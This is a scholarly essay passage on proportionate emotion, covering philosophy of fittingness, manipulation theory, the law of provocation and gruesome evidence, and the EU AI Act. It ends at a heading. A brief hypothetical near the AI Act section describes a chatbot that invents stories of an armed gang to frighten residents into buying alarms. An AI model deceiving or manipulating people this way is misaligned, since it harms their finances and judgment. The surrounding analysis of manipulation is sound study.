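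Moller tests the rival view with the example of a new parent whose joy has settled after a few weeks. Months later, a journal rejects the parent's article and everything seems hopeless, until a glimpse of the baby brings the joy back at full strength. The renewed joy seems fitting, but it would not be if the earlier joy had used up the reasons for it. This objection counts against the view that fading is required. But Marušić's claim, as Moller quotes it, is that over time "it becomes not wrong to grieve less", which only permits fading. If a range of intensities can be fitting, the lower limit could fall while the upper limit stays high, and both the parent's calm and the renewed joy would fit.

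Moller's question about timing is harder to answer. If it is fitting for grief to fade after about three months, why not after two hours, or only after ten years? He suspects that three months sounds reasonable only because that is roughly how long people grieve.

A stranger difficulty arises when a feeling is part of what the person feels bad about. Suppose you book a family holiday for the wrong week and regret how miserable the week turned out to be. Your regret helped make it miserable, which gives you more to regret. Suppose the lost holiday alone merits 10 units of regret, and each unit you feel makes the week bad enough to merit another half unit. If you feel 10, the fitting amount is 15. If you feel 15, it is 17.5. Your regret matches the fitting amount only at 20. So how much regret you ought to feel depends on how much you do feel, which is odd, because a standard for judging a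 response should not change whenever the response does. And if each unit of regret merited a whole further unit, the fitting amount would always be 10 units more than you felt.

One reply is that you should regret the booking and the lost holiday but not your own misery. That works for regret about a mistake, but people also regret outcomes, and a miserable week is an outcome. Allowing a range of right amounts would solve the problem when the emotion adds only a little to the reasons for feeling it. It would not help when the emotion adds a lot, as when a speaker frightens a crowd and then cites the crowd's fear as a further reason for alarm.

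### Love, ambition and forgiveness

Some of the feelings people most admire do not seem to depend on how valuable their objects are. Pettigrove points out that good parents do not love a ten-year-old more than her four-year-old sibling because she reasons better and has more developed tastes. He imagines a mother telling her child to do her best at school, "because if you don't, Mummy will be obliged to love you less". He also describes Joan, who spends thirty years on medieval Welsh literature. Her colleagues praise her passion without asking whether she could have devoted it to something more important. People who forgive also show favour to someone whose conduct merits the opposite, since an apology rarely makes up for a serious wrong.

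Parental love looks disproportionate only if the child's good qualities are what merit it. Pettigrove objects that if the child's potential merited it instead, parents would have to love a baby less if she were certain to die within a year. He also objects that the idea that every human being has infinite value could not explain why we should treat honest people better than liars. But if closeness affects what is fitting, as it seems to in grief, then being someone's child could merit the same love whether the child is patient or snarky, healthy or ill. Love could then be fitting without being proportional to the child's value.

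Forgiveness may well be a counterexample to the principle Pettigrove argues against, that our attitudes ought to be proportional to value. But it would be the moralistic fallacy again to conclude that a forgiven wrong merits less anger than it seemed to.

Joan's case counts against both a single right amount of emotion and a strict ranking. Pettigrove imagines two similar flatmates, one captivated by philosophy and the other by engineering, and sees no need to say that either is mistaken. A range of right amounts allows for this. Pettigrove suggests that a more moderate principle could set a minimum and a maximum, although he thinks it would still leave out what the person's character contributes. He also grants that something is wrong with a person who loves a cup of coffee as much as her child, or who wants to devote his life to building the world's largest ball of twine. *Commentary on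 Glen Pettigrove's 'What Virtue Adds to Value'* (2022) finds a less radical position in Aristotle, who holds that a wise decision must take account of overall value but is more than a calculation of utility.

### What a spectator can go along with

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith proposed a way to find the right amount of emotion without a common scale. For Smith, the proper strength of a passion is "the pitch which the spectator can go along with". The spectator is an impartial onlooker who, as Smith puts it, brings the case home to himself and imagines what the person in it should feel. He sees weakness or fury if the person's grief or resentment is much stronger than that, and insensibility or a lack of spirit if it is much weaker.

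The right intensity differs from one passion to another. According to Smith, people must restrain resentment more than almost any other passion, because the spectator sympathises with both sides and worries about what the offender may suffer. But the spectator also despises people who tamely put up with insults. He might want Marcus to calm down about the false report, but would be just as unimpressed if Marcus did not mind it.

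Smith's standard depends on what onlookers can easily imagine, which can differ from what a situation merits. He says that losing a leg is a more real calamity than losing a mistress, but that only the second would make a good tragedy, because heartbreak is easier to imagine than physical pain. He admits despising a man who cries out violently in pain, because he cannot share so strong a feeling. But gout hurts just as much when the onlookers have never had it. Smith is also often discussing how much emotion it is decent to express, and he allows that people sometimes cannot avoid feeling far more than that. In those cases his spectator judges the display, and the feeling itself may be proportionate.

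Spectators can also be biased. Marcus's friends, who already dislike the man, will go along with more anger than the man's friends will. People who look down on a group may find its members' grief excessive when the same grief in their own families would seem natural. The word "impartial" is supposed to exclude such spectators, but if it just means reacting with the right amount of emotion, we would have to know the right amount to recognise an impartial spectator. It is more useful to judge impartiality by things we can check, such as whether the spectators know the facts and whether they have anything to gain.

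Even well-informed spectators with nothing at stake have habits of feeling picked up from the people around them. Smith devoted a whole part of his book to the influence of custom and fashion on moral approval. These habits are a particular problem for judging persuasion that reaches a whole public. If everyone has spent a year reading furious messages about some offence, an ordinary onlooker may approve of fury partly because of the messages that the onlooker's approval was supposed to test.

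## When exaggerating an emotion makes an appeal faulty or manipulative

People can often tell whether a speaker's reasons support as much anger as the speaker is trying to arouse, even though nobody can say exactly how much anger an offence merits. Logicians have seldom asked whether a speaker's reasons support the intensity of an emotional appeal. Since at least 1662, when Antoine Arnauld published *The Art of Thinking*, most have treated appeals to emotion as fallacies or distractions from argument.

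Brinton (1988), in *Appeal to the Angry Emotions*, argues that some appeals to emotion are arguments and that some of these are good ones. Someone who wants you to pity a neighbour can weep, but she can also give you a reason to pity him, such as that he lost his home through no fault of his own. Her argument is meant to make you feel pity, not just agree that pity would be appropriate.

Brinton is mostly interested in indignation, which he defines roughly as a painful longing to see a deliberate and undeserved injury put right, whoever suffered it. He tests an appeal to indignation by asking whether the speaker's reasons, if true, would justify the emotion, and then whether they would justify its intensity. Whether the reasons are true is a separate question, as with any argument. Being left out of the thanks is a good reason for Dana to be angry, so an appeal that cites it passes the first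 test, but it fails the second if the speaker wants her to be furious.

### Douglass and Cleon

Brinton applies the tests to two speeches. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave one of them, *American Slavery, American Religion, and the Free Church of Scotland*, in a London chapel in May 1846. He spoke for three hours to between 2,500 and 3,000 people, seeking British support for abolition. He wanted slaveholders to meet condemnation everywhere they looked, until shame forced them to free the people they held.

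Most of Douglass's speech describes what slaveholders did, and such cruelty undoubtedly merits indignation. How much indignation slavery as a whole merits depends partly on how typical the cruelty was. Douglass himself asked whether his examples were exceptions, and answered by reading out the laws of the slave states. If more than seven slaves were found on a road without a white person, each could receive twenty lashes. The punishment for travelling at night without a pass was forty. In Virginia a black man could be executed for seventy-one crimes, only three of which carried the death penalty for a white man. These laws supported indignation at slavery as an institution, and not only at the people who committed particular atrocities.

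Some of Douglass's evidence was weaker. He told of a woman who jumped from a bridge rather than be recaptured, and named a congressman who said he had seen it. He gave no source for another story, about a man who fell dead after being sold away from his wife, but the speech would pass both tests without it. Brinton adds that Douglass thought no decent person could hear these facts without indignation, so a listener who felt none would show a defect of character.

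The other speech Brinton discusses is harder to judge. In 427 BC the Athenians put down a revolt by Mytilene, a city on Lesbos that had sided with Sparta. They voted to kill all its men and enslave the women and children, but met again the next day to reconsider. The politician Cleon urged them to keep to the sentence. He argued that the Mytileneans had kept their own government, walls and warships and that Athens had treated them well, so they could not plead oppression and had simply joined its enemies. If this was true, the Athenians had good reason to be angry, but Brinton advises reading the surrounding history before deciding that it was.

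Whether the Athenians had reason to be as angry as Cleon wanted is a separate question. In Thucydides' account, Cleon told them that "all attacked you without distinction" and urged them to recall how they had felt when they were in danger. His opponent Diodotus answered that the common people had taken no part in the revolt and had surrendered the city as soon as they got weapons. If Diodotus was right, intense anger could have been fitting toward the leaders but not toward the whole population. The revolt had not become less serious overnight, so asking the Athenians to recall their earlier anger was not in itself an exaggeration, but being angrier the day before does not show that they were right to be.

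The third question Brinton notes about the speech is whether the action Cleon wanted was appropriate. Diodotus concentrated on this, saying that however guilty he might prove the Mytileneans to be, he would not advise killing them unless it served Athens. He argued that it would not, because future rebels would fight to the end if surrender could not save them. So an Athenian could have agreed with Cleon about how angry to be and still voted against him. Diodotus won narrowly, and the Athenians called off the massacre, but on Cleon's motion they still executed more than a thousand men they held chiefly responsible.

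Brinton doesn't explain how to determine how much indignation a set of reasons supports. He thinks such judgments are inexact but not arbitrary, like good criticism of a novel. *A Normative Pragmatic Perspective on Appealing to Emotions in Argumentation* (Manolescu, 2006) reports his later suggestion that ideal embellishment would make an audience experience a situation just as first-hand observers would. Manolescu objects that most embellishment, such as repetition, allusion and exclamation, doesn't try to recreate a scene. Another problem is that first-hand observers can overreact, as passengers often do when a plane hits harmless turbulence.

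Manolescu proposes asking whether an appeal's intensity fits both the rest of the argument and the audience's expectations for the occasion. This is a sensible way to judge how much emotion a speaker shows, but it is less useful for judging what an audience ought to feel, since people at a rally may expect a furious speech even if the grievance is minor.

### How speakers inflate an emotion

Suppose a health authority plans to close a town's emergency department. Ambulances will take ten minutes longer to reach a hospital, and the best estimate is that this will cause one extra death every few years. The residents have good reason to worry, but a campaigner wants to terrify them.

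She could tell the residents that the closure will kill someone every week. This is catastrophizing, treating a bad outcome as far worse, or far more certain, than the evidence supports. She could also catastrophize without changing the number, by presenting a tentative estimate as beyond dispute. In either case, the residents' terror may fit what they now believe, so her appeal can pass both of Brinton's tests and fail only because that belief is false. Brinton quotes the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who described how people make similar errors in anger when they imagine an injury where there was none or think a real one greater than it was.

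Suppose instead that the campaigner tells only the truth, but every leaflet carries the story of a man who really did die in an ambulance, and none mentions that the larger hospital has better equipment. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, holds that people should ideally attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation. The leaflets draw far too much attention to one relevant fact and none to another. This often leads to false beliefs as well, because residents may conclude that such deaths are common. But a resident who knew the exact risk could still be unable to think about anything else, and then the only fault would be the misplaced attention.

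A speaker can also use an emotion about an unrelated matter. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is anxious about possible layoffs at work. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of her job, hoping that the anxiety will make her easier to bully. Her anxiety may be entirely fitting, but Noggle objects that Jack has made her focus on something irrelevant to the decision, which is a fault of attention.

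But Jill might stop thinking about her job and still be agitated, and so become more upset about the holiday than she otherwise would. She would have no false beliefs about the holiday and would be attending to the right things, and the only fault would be that her feelings about it were too strong. The campaigner would be attempting something similar if she opened a public meeting with a recording of sirens. How much arousal carries over in practice is an empirical question.

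Repetition is harder to classify because it can involve several faults at once. If the campaigner has a crowd chant "they are leaving us to die", the chant may make the claim seem more credible (a fault of belief), keep it in people's minds (a fault of attention), or just work them up (a fault of bare intensity). Repeating the claim gives the crowd no new reasons, but it can be harmless if people weren't listening the first time.

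Brinton acknowledges that speakers arouse anger by means other than argument, but he thinks we can fairly complain when they deceptively mix those means with arguments. Listeners worked up by sirens and chanting may then think the strength of the campaigner's case is what agitated them. Intensity alone is also the hardest fault to detect from outside, because the residents could answer every factual question about the closure correctly.

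### What makes it manipulation

A faulty appeal may not be manipulative, since the speaker can make an honest mistake. This point is central to Noggle's theory of manipulation, which compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. For example, a belief should be true, and an emotion should be appropriate and draw attention to things to the extent that they matter. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from what the influencer considers its ideal setting.

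Noggle applies this to intensity. If Smith gets Jones to be very angry, we can't tell whether he has manipulated her until we know how angry he thinks she should be, how angry he thinks she already is, and what effect he expects to have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he thinks her anger is at 20 and should be at 30. He would be manipulating her if he tried to raise it to 70 or, by the same reasoning, to lower it to 5. Raising it to 70 would not be manipulation if he thought 70 was the right level, even if he was badly wrong.

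Noggle uses the influencer's standard for two reasons. It makes manipulation parallel to lying, since someone who sincerely says something false has not lied. It also means that people can tell when they are manipulating, which they would need to do to obey a rule against it. The standard also avoids the question of how much anger Jones's situation really merits, which Noggle doubts has an objective answer. But applying it requires finding out what Smith thinks, which Noggle admits is very difficult, especially with strangers.

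The philosopher Anne Barnhill defends a variant, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). In her view, manipulators directly influence a person's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of their ideals, in ways that are typically or probably against that person's interests. Excessive guilt and excessive fear both fall short of the ideals for emotions, so on either theory someone who deliberately induces them is usually manipulating. But Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, sometimes judging by the influencer's standard and sometimes by an objective one. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, prefer the objective standard.

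Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, says that someone manipulates you if he tries to get you to do, think or feel something and chooses his method without regard to whether it reveals to you any reasons you have for it. Such a manipulator is careless, but need not want you to make a mistake. An emotional appeal need not be manipulative on this view, because Klenk allows in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a picture or a display of feeling can help someone recognise her reasons.

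Under his definition, whether a speaker manipulates an audience doesn't depend on how much emotion results. A careless speaker manipulates the audience even if she happens to produce the right amount of fear. A speaker who chooses her words to show people the danger doesn't manipulate them if she accidentally frightens them too much.

To apply Noggle's account to a language model, we would have to know how much emotion the model considers appropriate, if it considers any amount appropriate. Klenk's account is easier to apply, at least to the people who build the model. If developers train it to use whatever wording changes the most minds, and don't care whether that wording shows readers what reasons they have, their influence is careless in his sense even if nobody meant to exaggerate. Klenk leaves open whether software such as a recommender system can itself be a manipulator or is only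 a tool for manipulating.

### Persuaders who overshoot

Klenk quotes Barnhill's case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend, he tells her repeatedly that if she goes, he and her mother will be "sick with fear". He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he sincerely thinks she should. She cancels the trip.

On Noggle's account, Mike has not manipulated Janice, because he was trying to make her feel what he thought she should, even though few people would think that a holiday in New York merits extreme guilt. Noggle says the same of a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears and of an advertiser who believes his own advertisements. He adds that we can condemn the racist for his racism, and that a sincere racist may even be worse than one who is pretending.

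Barnhill presents Mike's guilt trip as manipulation, which fits her definition if we use an objective standard. Janice feels far guiltier than she should and misses a holiday as a result. Klenk also counts it as manipulation, though he doesn't explain how his definition applies. Telling Janice once that her parents would worry might have shown her a reason to reconsider. Presumably Mike kept saying it all weekend because it was wearing her down, without caring whether it showed her any reason.

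Noggle's verdict is reasonable as a judgment of Mike's honesty, since Mike was sincere, but it seems too generous as a description of what happened to Janice, whose guilt was out of proportion. Separating these two questions resolves much of the disagreement.

Other speakers exaggerate on purpose because they think their audience feels too little. This is different from telling the truth vividly, though the two are easy to confuse. In the version of his London speech that he later printed in *My Bondage and My Freedom*, Douglass read out the numbers of lashes and then told his listeners that he feared they did not understand them. "You must bring it before your mind", he said, and described a naked person tied to a stake and a man with a knotted whip. They already had the facts, and he was trying to make them feel what the facts merited. Noggle discusses a similar case, in which someone vividly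 describes starving children in Rwanda so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. He thinks this may be non-rational persuasion but is not manipulation.

Suppose a charity worker believes a famine has killed 20,000 people. She knows her audience has grown used to such reports, so she says 100,000, hoping they will feel as sad as 20,000 deaths should make them. If she succeeds, their sadness will fit the facts but be too weak for what they believe. Noggle would still consider her a manipulator, because he counts every lie as manipulation, even one that improves the audience's emotions. Klenk would presumably agree, because the invented figure doesn't reveal the real reason the audience has to be sad.

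The case is less clear if she gives the true figure and exaggerates only in her manner. Suppose the audience's sadness is at 10 and she thinks it should be at 40. She expects it to fade on the way home, so she pleads and repeats herself to raise it to 60 for the evening. Noggle says in a footnote that, strictly speaking, manipulators try to make someone fall further short of the ideal than that person already does. The audience starts 30 points below the ideal and would end up 20 points above it, which is closer. If distance from the ideal is the right measure, she is not manipulating them, although she is deliberately trying to make them feel more than she thinks they should. Noggle doesn't say whether it is.

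Exaggerating for a numb audience has practical risks even when the speaker means well. Some listeners will not be numb, and they will overreact. The exaggeration may also make numbness worse. Frederick Douglass complained that people in Britain used the word "slavery" for drunkenness, hard work and not having the vote, and he feared that this had lessened their horror at actual slavery.

### Pressure without exaggeration

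A message can also manipulate people without making an emotion too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail as tactics that don't seem to work by causing faulty beliefs or emotions. In one of Klenk's examples, a man who is a terrible cook tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. If he means it, her fear may be proportionate. In another, Taylor hates drinking but joins in to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house. His worry about losing the room may also be proportionate.

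In 2025 Noggle proposed that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which would make pressure another way of leading them into a mistake. This fits a parent who gives in to nagging and regrets it, but it is less convincing for Taylor, who may have sensibly decided that the room is worth a few beers.

Klenk also describes a politician who makes sexist remarks to anger his opponents, because he expects their protests to put off undecided voters. Their anger is proportionate to his remarks, so someone who checked only for proportionality would miss that he is using it against them.

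Not all emotional pressure is objectionable. In 1917 the suffrage campaigner Carrie Chapman Catt asked members of the US Congress how they would one day explain to their wives and daughters why they had left them to beg for the vote. Those who had helped to keep women from voting had something to be ashamed of. According to *Shaming Into Argumentation* (2006), Catt's appeal put legitimate pressure on the members to support women's suffrage or argue openly against it, whereas an appeal that makes an act seem more shameful than it is may shut down dialogue.

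## How courts judge whether an emotional response was proportionate

Juries have judged whether people's anger was proportionate for centuries, mostly in murder trials. In England and the countries that inherited its law, someone who killed deliberately in a rage could be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder if the rage had a good enough explanation. Lawyers call this a partial defence because it reduces the crime without excusing it. The defence often decided whether the killer lived, since judges had to sentence every convicted murderer to death.

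Like Adam Smith's spectator, jurors should know the facts and have nothing to gain, but in a provocation case they judge whether the defendant's anger was excusable rather than whether it was fitting. Judges have usually described the defence as a concession to human frailty. In the Privy Council's *Attorney General for Jersey v. Holley* (2005), the majority found it difficult to imagine a taunt to which killing would be a reasonable response. A jury can still accept the defence while thinking that the defendant was far angrier than the situation merited, provided that an ordinary person might have been too.

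### Three versions of the defence

English judges developed the defence of provocation, and Parliament amended it in 1957. Jurors had to decide whether something done or said had made the defendant lose self-control, and then whether it was enough to make a "reasonable man" do as the defendant did. The courts used "reasonable man" to mean someone with ordinary self-control.

The Privy Council said that jurors should judge how serious the provocation was given the defendant's own circumstances, but hold him to the self-control of an ordinary person of his age and sex. If a man addicted to sniffing glue kills someone who nags him about it, jurors should consider that the addiction made the nagging more hurtful, but not that it may also have made him quicker to fly into a rage. This is one way to distinguish Marcus, whose visa gives him more to be angry about, from a man who merely has a bad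 temper.

Earlier courts had made less allowance for circumstances. In 1954 the House of Lords upheld the death sentence of an impotent 18-year-old who had stabbed a prostitute after she humiliated him over his impotence. The trial judge had told the jury to consider how an ordinary man, not an impotent one, would have reacted. Lords Bingham and Hoffmann, who dissented in the Jersey case, pointed out that the humiliation would have hurt such a man less. They also wanted jurors to be freer to consider a condition such as severe depression when judging self-control. The majority replied that Parliament had set a single standard of self-control. They accepted that some defendants could not meet it, but thought the separate defence of diminished responsibility should deal with mental abnormality.

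Jurors also had to consider whether an ordinary person would have gone as far as killing, because someone who lost control might only have thrown a plate. Before 1957, when words alone could not count as provocation, courts mainly compared the violence of the provocation with the violence of the response. Courts could do this without asking how angry the defendant should have been.

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, proposed a broader defence in its 1962 Model Penal Code, which it wrote as a guide for state legislatures. Under section 210.3, murder becomes manslaughter if the killer acted under "extreme mental or emotional disturbance" for which there is a reasonable explanation or excuse. The killer need not have reacted at once or to any particular type of provocation. Jurors judge whether the explanation or excuse is reasonable from the viewpoint of someone in the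 killer's situation, and they assume that the facts were as the killer believed them to be. This test is more generous than evidence-relative fit, because a man who convinces himself without evidence that his brother is poisoning him is judged as if that were true.

The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* replaced the defence of provocation in England and Wales with one called loss of control. Under sections 54 and 55, the loss of control must have a "qualifying trigger". One trigger is fear of serious violence from the victim. The other is something done or said that amounted to extremely grave circumstances and gave the killer a "justifiable sense of being seriously wronged". Jurors must also consider whether someone of the killer's age and sex, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted similarly in the same circumstances.

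| Defence | Acceptable causes | What jurors assess | Whose standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provocation, as amended in 1957 | Anything done or said that made the killer lose self-control | The loss of control and the killing | An ordinary person of the killer's age and sex, facing a provocation as grave as it was for the killer |
| Extreme emotional disturbance | Anything that reasonably explains or excuses the disturbance | The disturbance | A person in the killer's situation, with the facts as the killer believed them |
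| Loss of control | Fear of serious violence, or a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged in extremely grave circumstances | The whole reaction, including the killing | A person of the killer's age and sex, in the same circumstances, with normal tolerance and self-restraint |

The 2009 test separates the cause of anger from its intensity more clearly than the old one did. Being left out of the thanks might give Dana a justifiable sense of being wronged, but not of being seriously wronged, and the circumstances would not be extremely grave. Her anger would therefore fail the test's trigger requirement before anyone compared her reaction with a normal person's.

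### A rejected suitor

In *People v. Casassa* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals decided how to apply the American test, which New York had adopted almost word for word. Victor Casassa met Victoria Lo Consolo, who lived in the same apartment complex, in August 1976, and they dated casually. In November she told him that she was not falling in love with him, which he said devastated him. He broke into the apartment below hers several times to eavesdrop. He also broke into her apartment while she was out and lay in her bed, carrying a knife. In February he brought her wine and liquor, and when she refused the gift, he stabbed her to death.

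Casassa admitted the killing, so the only issue at trial was his emotional state. A defense psychiatrist testified that Casassa had become obsessed with Lo Consolo, and that the obsession and his personality had together produced an extreme disturbance. A prosecution psychiatrist said Casassa had created the stress himself, mostly out of a fantasy. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, apparently accepted that the disturbance was extreme but found it too peculiar to Casassa to be reasonable, and convicted him of murder.

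The New York Court of Appeals rejected Casassa's argument that the reasonableness of his reaction should be judged entirely from his own point of view. Whether he was really disturbed depended only on his own state of mind, but the court held that whether the disturbance had a reasonable explanation was partly an objective question. Under an entirely subjective test, emotions would be easier to excuse the more unusual they were.

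Disappointment was presumably the right kind of emotion for Casassa to feel about being turned down, but the trial judge found it too extreme. He could see that Casassa's reaction went far beyond what a few months of casual dating merits without knowing exactly how much disappointment that would be. The appeal judges admitted that their test provides "no precise guidelines" and leaves much to the jury's judgment. This imprecision is tolerable in a case like Casassa's, but the outcome of a borderline case may depend on which side has the burden of proof. In New York, the defendant must establish the disturbance and its reasonable explanation. In England, once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

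The judges also stressed that the disturbance needs a reasonable explanation but the killing does not. In principle, someone with good reason to be distraught could qualify even if what he did was monstrous.

### Emotion as a force and as a judgment

Casassa's argument would have been stronger if the defence existed simply because emotion can overpower people. Dan Kahan and Martha Nussbaum called this the mechanistic conception in their 1996 article *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Criminal Law*. Emotions, on this view, are thoughtless surges that excuse people to the extent that they take away control. On the rival, evaluative conception, an emotion expresses a judgment about what matters, so others can assess how reasonable it is as well as how strong.

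Kahan and Nussbaum argued that courts talk about emotion in mechanistic terms but mostly decide cases by evaluating it. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Perplexed–once more–by “emotions in criminal law,” Part 2*, Kahan illustrates this with old Oklahoma decisions about men who killed over adultery. The judges described how discovering adultery unseats a man's reason, but they reserved their sympathy for a "man of good character" and withheld it from a "rounder and libertine", even though a libertine might be just as shocked. Courts also treated a man who killed his wife's lover more leniently than one who killed his mistress's lover, although both might have been equally out of control.

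The evaluative conception explains these verdicts better, as well as why Casassa's defense failed despite his extreme disturbance. But the Oklahoma judges mainly evaluated whether a man was entitled to be enraged at all. Once they decided he was, they had little need to ask how much rage the adultery merited. The cases are therefore better evidence that courts judge whether anger is warranted than that they can judge precisely how much is warranted.

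Kahan later rejected the theory in a 2011 essay, but in a later post he doubted his reasons for rejecting it. The theory had appealed to him partly because judges who recognise that they are evaluating emotions can do so openly, and others can then argue with the values they apply.

### Excusing men who kill women

The values in the Oklahoma cases were open to argument, as were those of the English judge John Holt, who in 1707 called adultery "the highest invasion of property". Feminist critics have objected for decades that partial defences treat men's possessive anger as understandable and so reduce the blame for killing women.

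The American reform, which was meant to replace rigid rules with a more humane test, may have made this problem worse. Nourse (1997), in *Passion's Progress*, studied fifteen years of passion-murder cases and found that in many there was no infidelity and the victim had only wanted to leave. In states that had adopted the reform, juries could consider manslaughter when a woman had moved her furniture out, planned a divorce or sought a protective order, and in one case when a fiancée had danced with another man. A jury allowed to consider manslaughter may still reject it, and Casassa's defence failed. Still, the test has the same weakness as Smith's spectator, because what jurors find understandable depends on what their society has taught them.

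Several legislatures responded by abolishing the provocation defence, including Victoria, Australia, in 2005 and New Zealand in 2009. In England, Parliament instead restricted which emotions could count. Under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, jurors must disregard sexual infidelity when deciding whether there was a qualifying trigger, and the defence is not available to someone who acts in a considered desire for revenge. *‘Endlessly Valuable’ Discursive Work* (2019), an article on men who kill their partners, calls the effect of the English reform revolutionary. But in *R v Clinton* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that jurors could still consider infidelity as part of the context if there was another qualifying trigger.

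Parliament also dropped the old requirement that the loss of control be sudden. That requirement had favoured people who lash out over abused women, some of whom killed after years of fear. The fear trigger can also help these women, but they must still have lost self-control.

When Parliament banned infidelity as a trigger, it made a moral and political decision that a betrayed spouse's anger should not reduce the blame for a killing. The spouse may still have good reason to be very angry, so the statute does not show how much anger infidelity merits.

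The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026) provisionally proposes that defendants who intended to kill but have a partial defence should be guilty of "murder with a partial defence" instead of manslaughter. They would still avoid the mandatory life sentence. The Commission left the definition of loss of control to a later consultation.

### Keeping emotion out of a verdict

Lawyers can also arouse emotion in the people who decide a case. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors’ Emotional Responses* (Salerno and Phalen, 2020) quotes the official note to the rule, which defines unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision "on an improper basis", often an emotional one.

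An emotion can be proportionate and still be an improper basis for a verdict. A photograph of a murdered woman may horrify jurors, which is surely fitting, but their horror doesn't help to show who killed her. The same photograph might be good evidence of how she died. In an Alabama case that Salerno and Phalen describe, an injured man offered photographs of the bloodstained crane that he blamed for his injuries. The defence objected that a picture without the blood would have shown the machine's condition just as well. The court admitted the photographs because they were relevant to damages.

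Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, tested whether gruesome evidence influences jurors. They randomly assigned 102 psychology students to six versions of a criminal case. The written evidence was either gruesome, with detailed descriptions of wounds to the victim's neck, or milder, and the students saw gruesome photographs, neutral ones or none. Students who saw gruesome photographs reported more intense emotions than those who saw none, including more anger at the defendant. The researchers found no effect of the gruesome wording on students' emotions or on how often they convicted, though with an average of only 17 students per version, they could have missed a modest effect. The results don't support the idea that gruesome descriptions affect jurors as photographs do.

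In an experiment by Salerno and Phalen, mock jurors read about a man who was suing the manufacturer of a guardrail that had severed his leg in a car accident. Some also saw a picture of the leg, and they reported more disgust. The more disgusted jurors tended to find the man's other evidence more convincing and the company's less convincing, even when it had nothing to do with the injury. Jurors who viewed the evidence this way were more likely to hold the company liable. The picture made no difference to the damages jurors awarded, even though the severity of an injury matters more to damages than to liability.

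The wider evidence on gruesome photographs is mixed. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) cites a 2018 meta-analysis in which guilty verdicts were slightly more common with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones. The difference was larger between gruesome photographs and no pictures, so some of the influence may come from seeing pictures rather than from horror. The paper also reviews nine published studies of whether emotion explains the effect. Disgust seemed to explain it, while fear and general bad feeling did not, and most studies found no such role for anger or sadness. Most of the samples were small and unrepresentative. These experiments can show that emotion affects a verdict, but none establishes that jurors felt more disgust than a severed leg or a slashed neck merits.

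### Grief at a sentencing and distress in a lawsuit

Emotion can have more bearing on a sentence than on a verdict, because the harm a crime caused may affect how severe the punishment should be. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) concerned a man who had killed a mother and her two-year-old daughter. The woman's three-year-old son survived, and his grandmother told the sentencing jury that he cried for his mother. The US Supreme Court overruled its recent decisions and held that the Constitution does not generally forbid such victim impact evidence, even when jurors are deciding whether to impose the death penalty.

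The majority reasoned that jurors who hear about the defendant's life should also be able to hear about the harm the victim's death has caused. On this view, the grandmother's testimony can correct an underreaction by jurors. Critics worry that a killer may be sentenced to death because his victim's relatives speak well, while an equally guilty killer is spared because his victim had no family. This could happen even if the relatives' grief is entirely proportionate. The Court kept a limit on evidence so unduly prejudicial that it makes the trial fundamentally unfair, but it did not tell judges how to decide when emotion is excessive.

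American law comes closest to judging the intensity of a feeling directly when someone sues over emotional distress. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, a person can sue someone who intentionally or recklessly causes severe distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. According to its commentary, the distress must be so severe that no reasonable person could be expected to endure it, and must also be reasonable and justified in the circumstances. People generally cannot recover damages for exaggerated distress. If Dana sued her colleague, a judge would probably dismiss the case without deciding how upset she should have been, because leaving someone out of the thanks is not outrageous.

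An exception applies when the defendant knows that a person is unusually susceptible. Someone who torments a neighbour with a known terror of dogs cannot escape liability by pointing out that most people would have been less frightened, because the defendant exploited the neighbour's unusual fear, even if that fear was far greater than the dog merited.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

European lawmakers took a different approach to emotional influence by AI. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have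 made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Disproportionate emotion is neither necessary nor sufficient for a breach of Article 5(1)(a). Suppose the burglar-alarm company uses a chatbot that invents stories about an armed gang. One resident lies awake for a month but does nothing. Her fear is excessive, but her case would be hard to bring because she made no decision. Another resident spends her savings on an alarm system she does not need. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot impaired her judgment and changed her decision, and that her loss was significant, but would not have to work out how much fear two burgled sheds merit.

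## Whether people agree on how much emotion is merited

The judgment of jurors or onlookers is a useful check on an emotion only if others in their place would have judged it similarly. Researchers can test this by showing many people the same situation and asking how strong a response it merits. Researchers who tested emotional arguments found little agreement, while those who tested outrage at companies that injured their customers found a great deal, but the two results are compatible.

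### Rating emotional appeals

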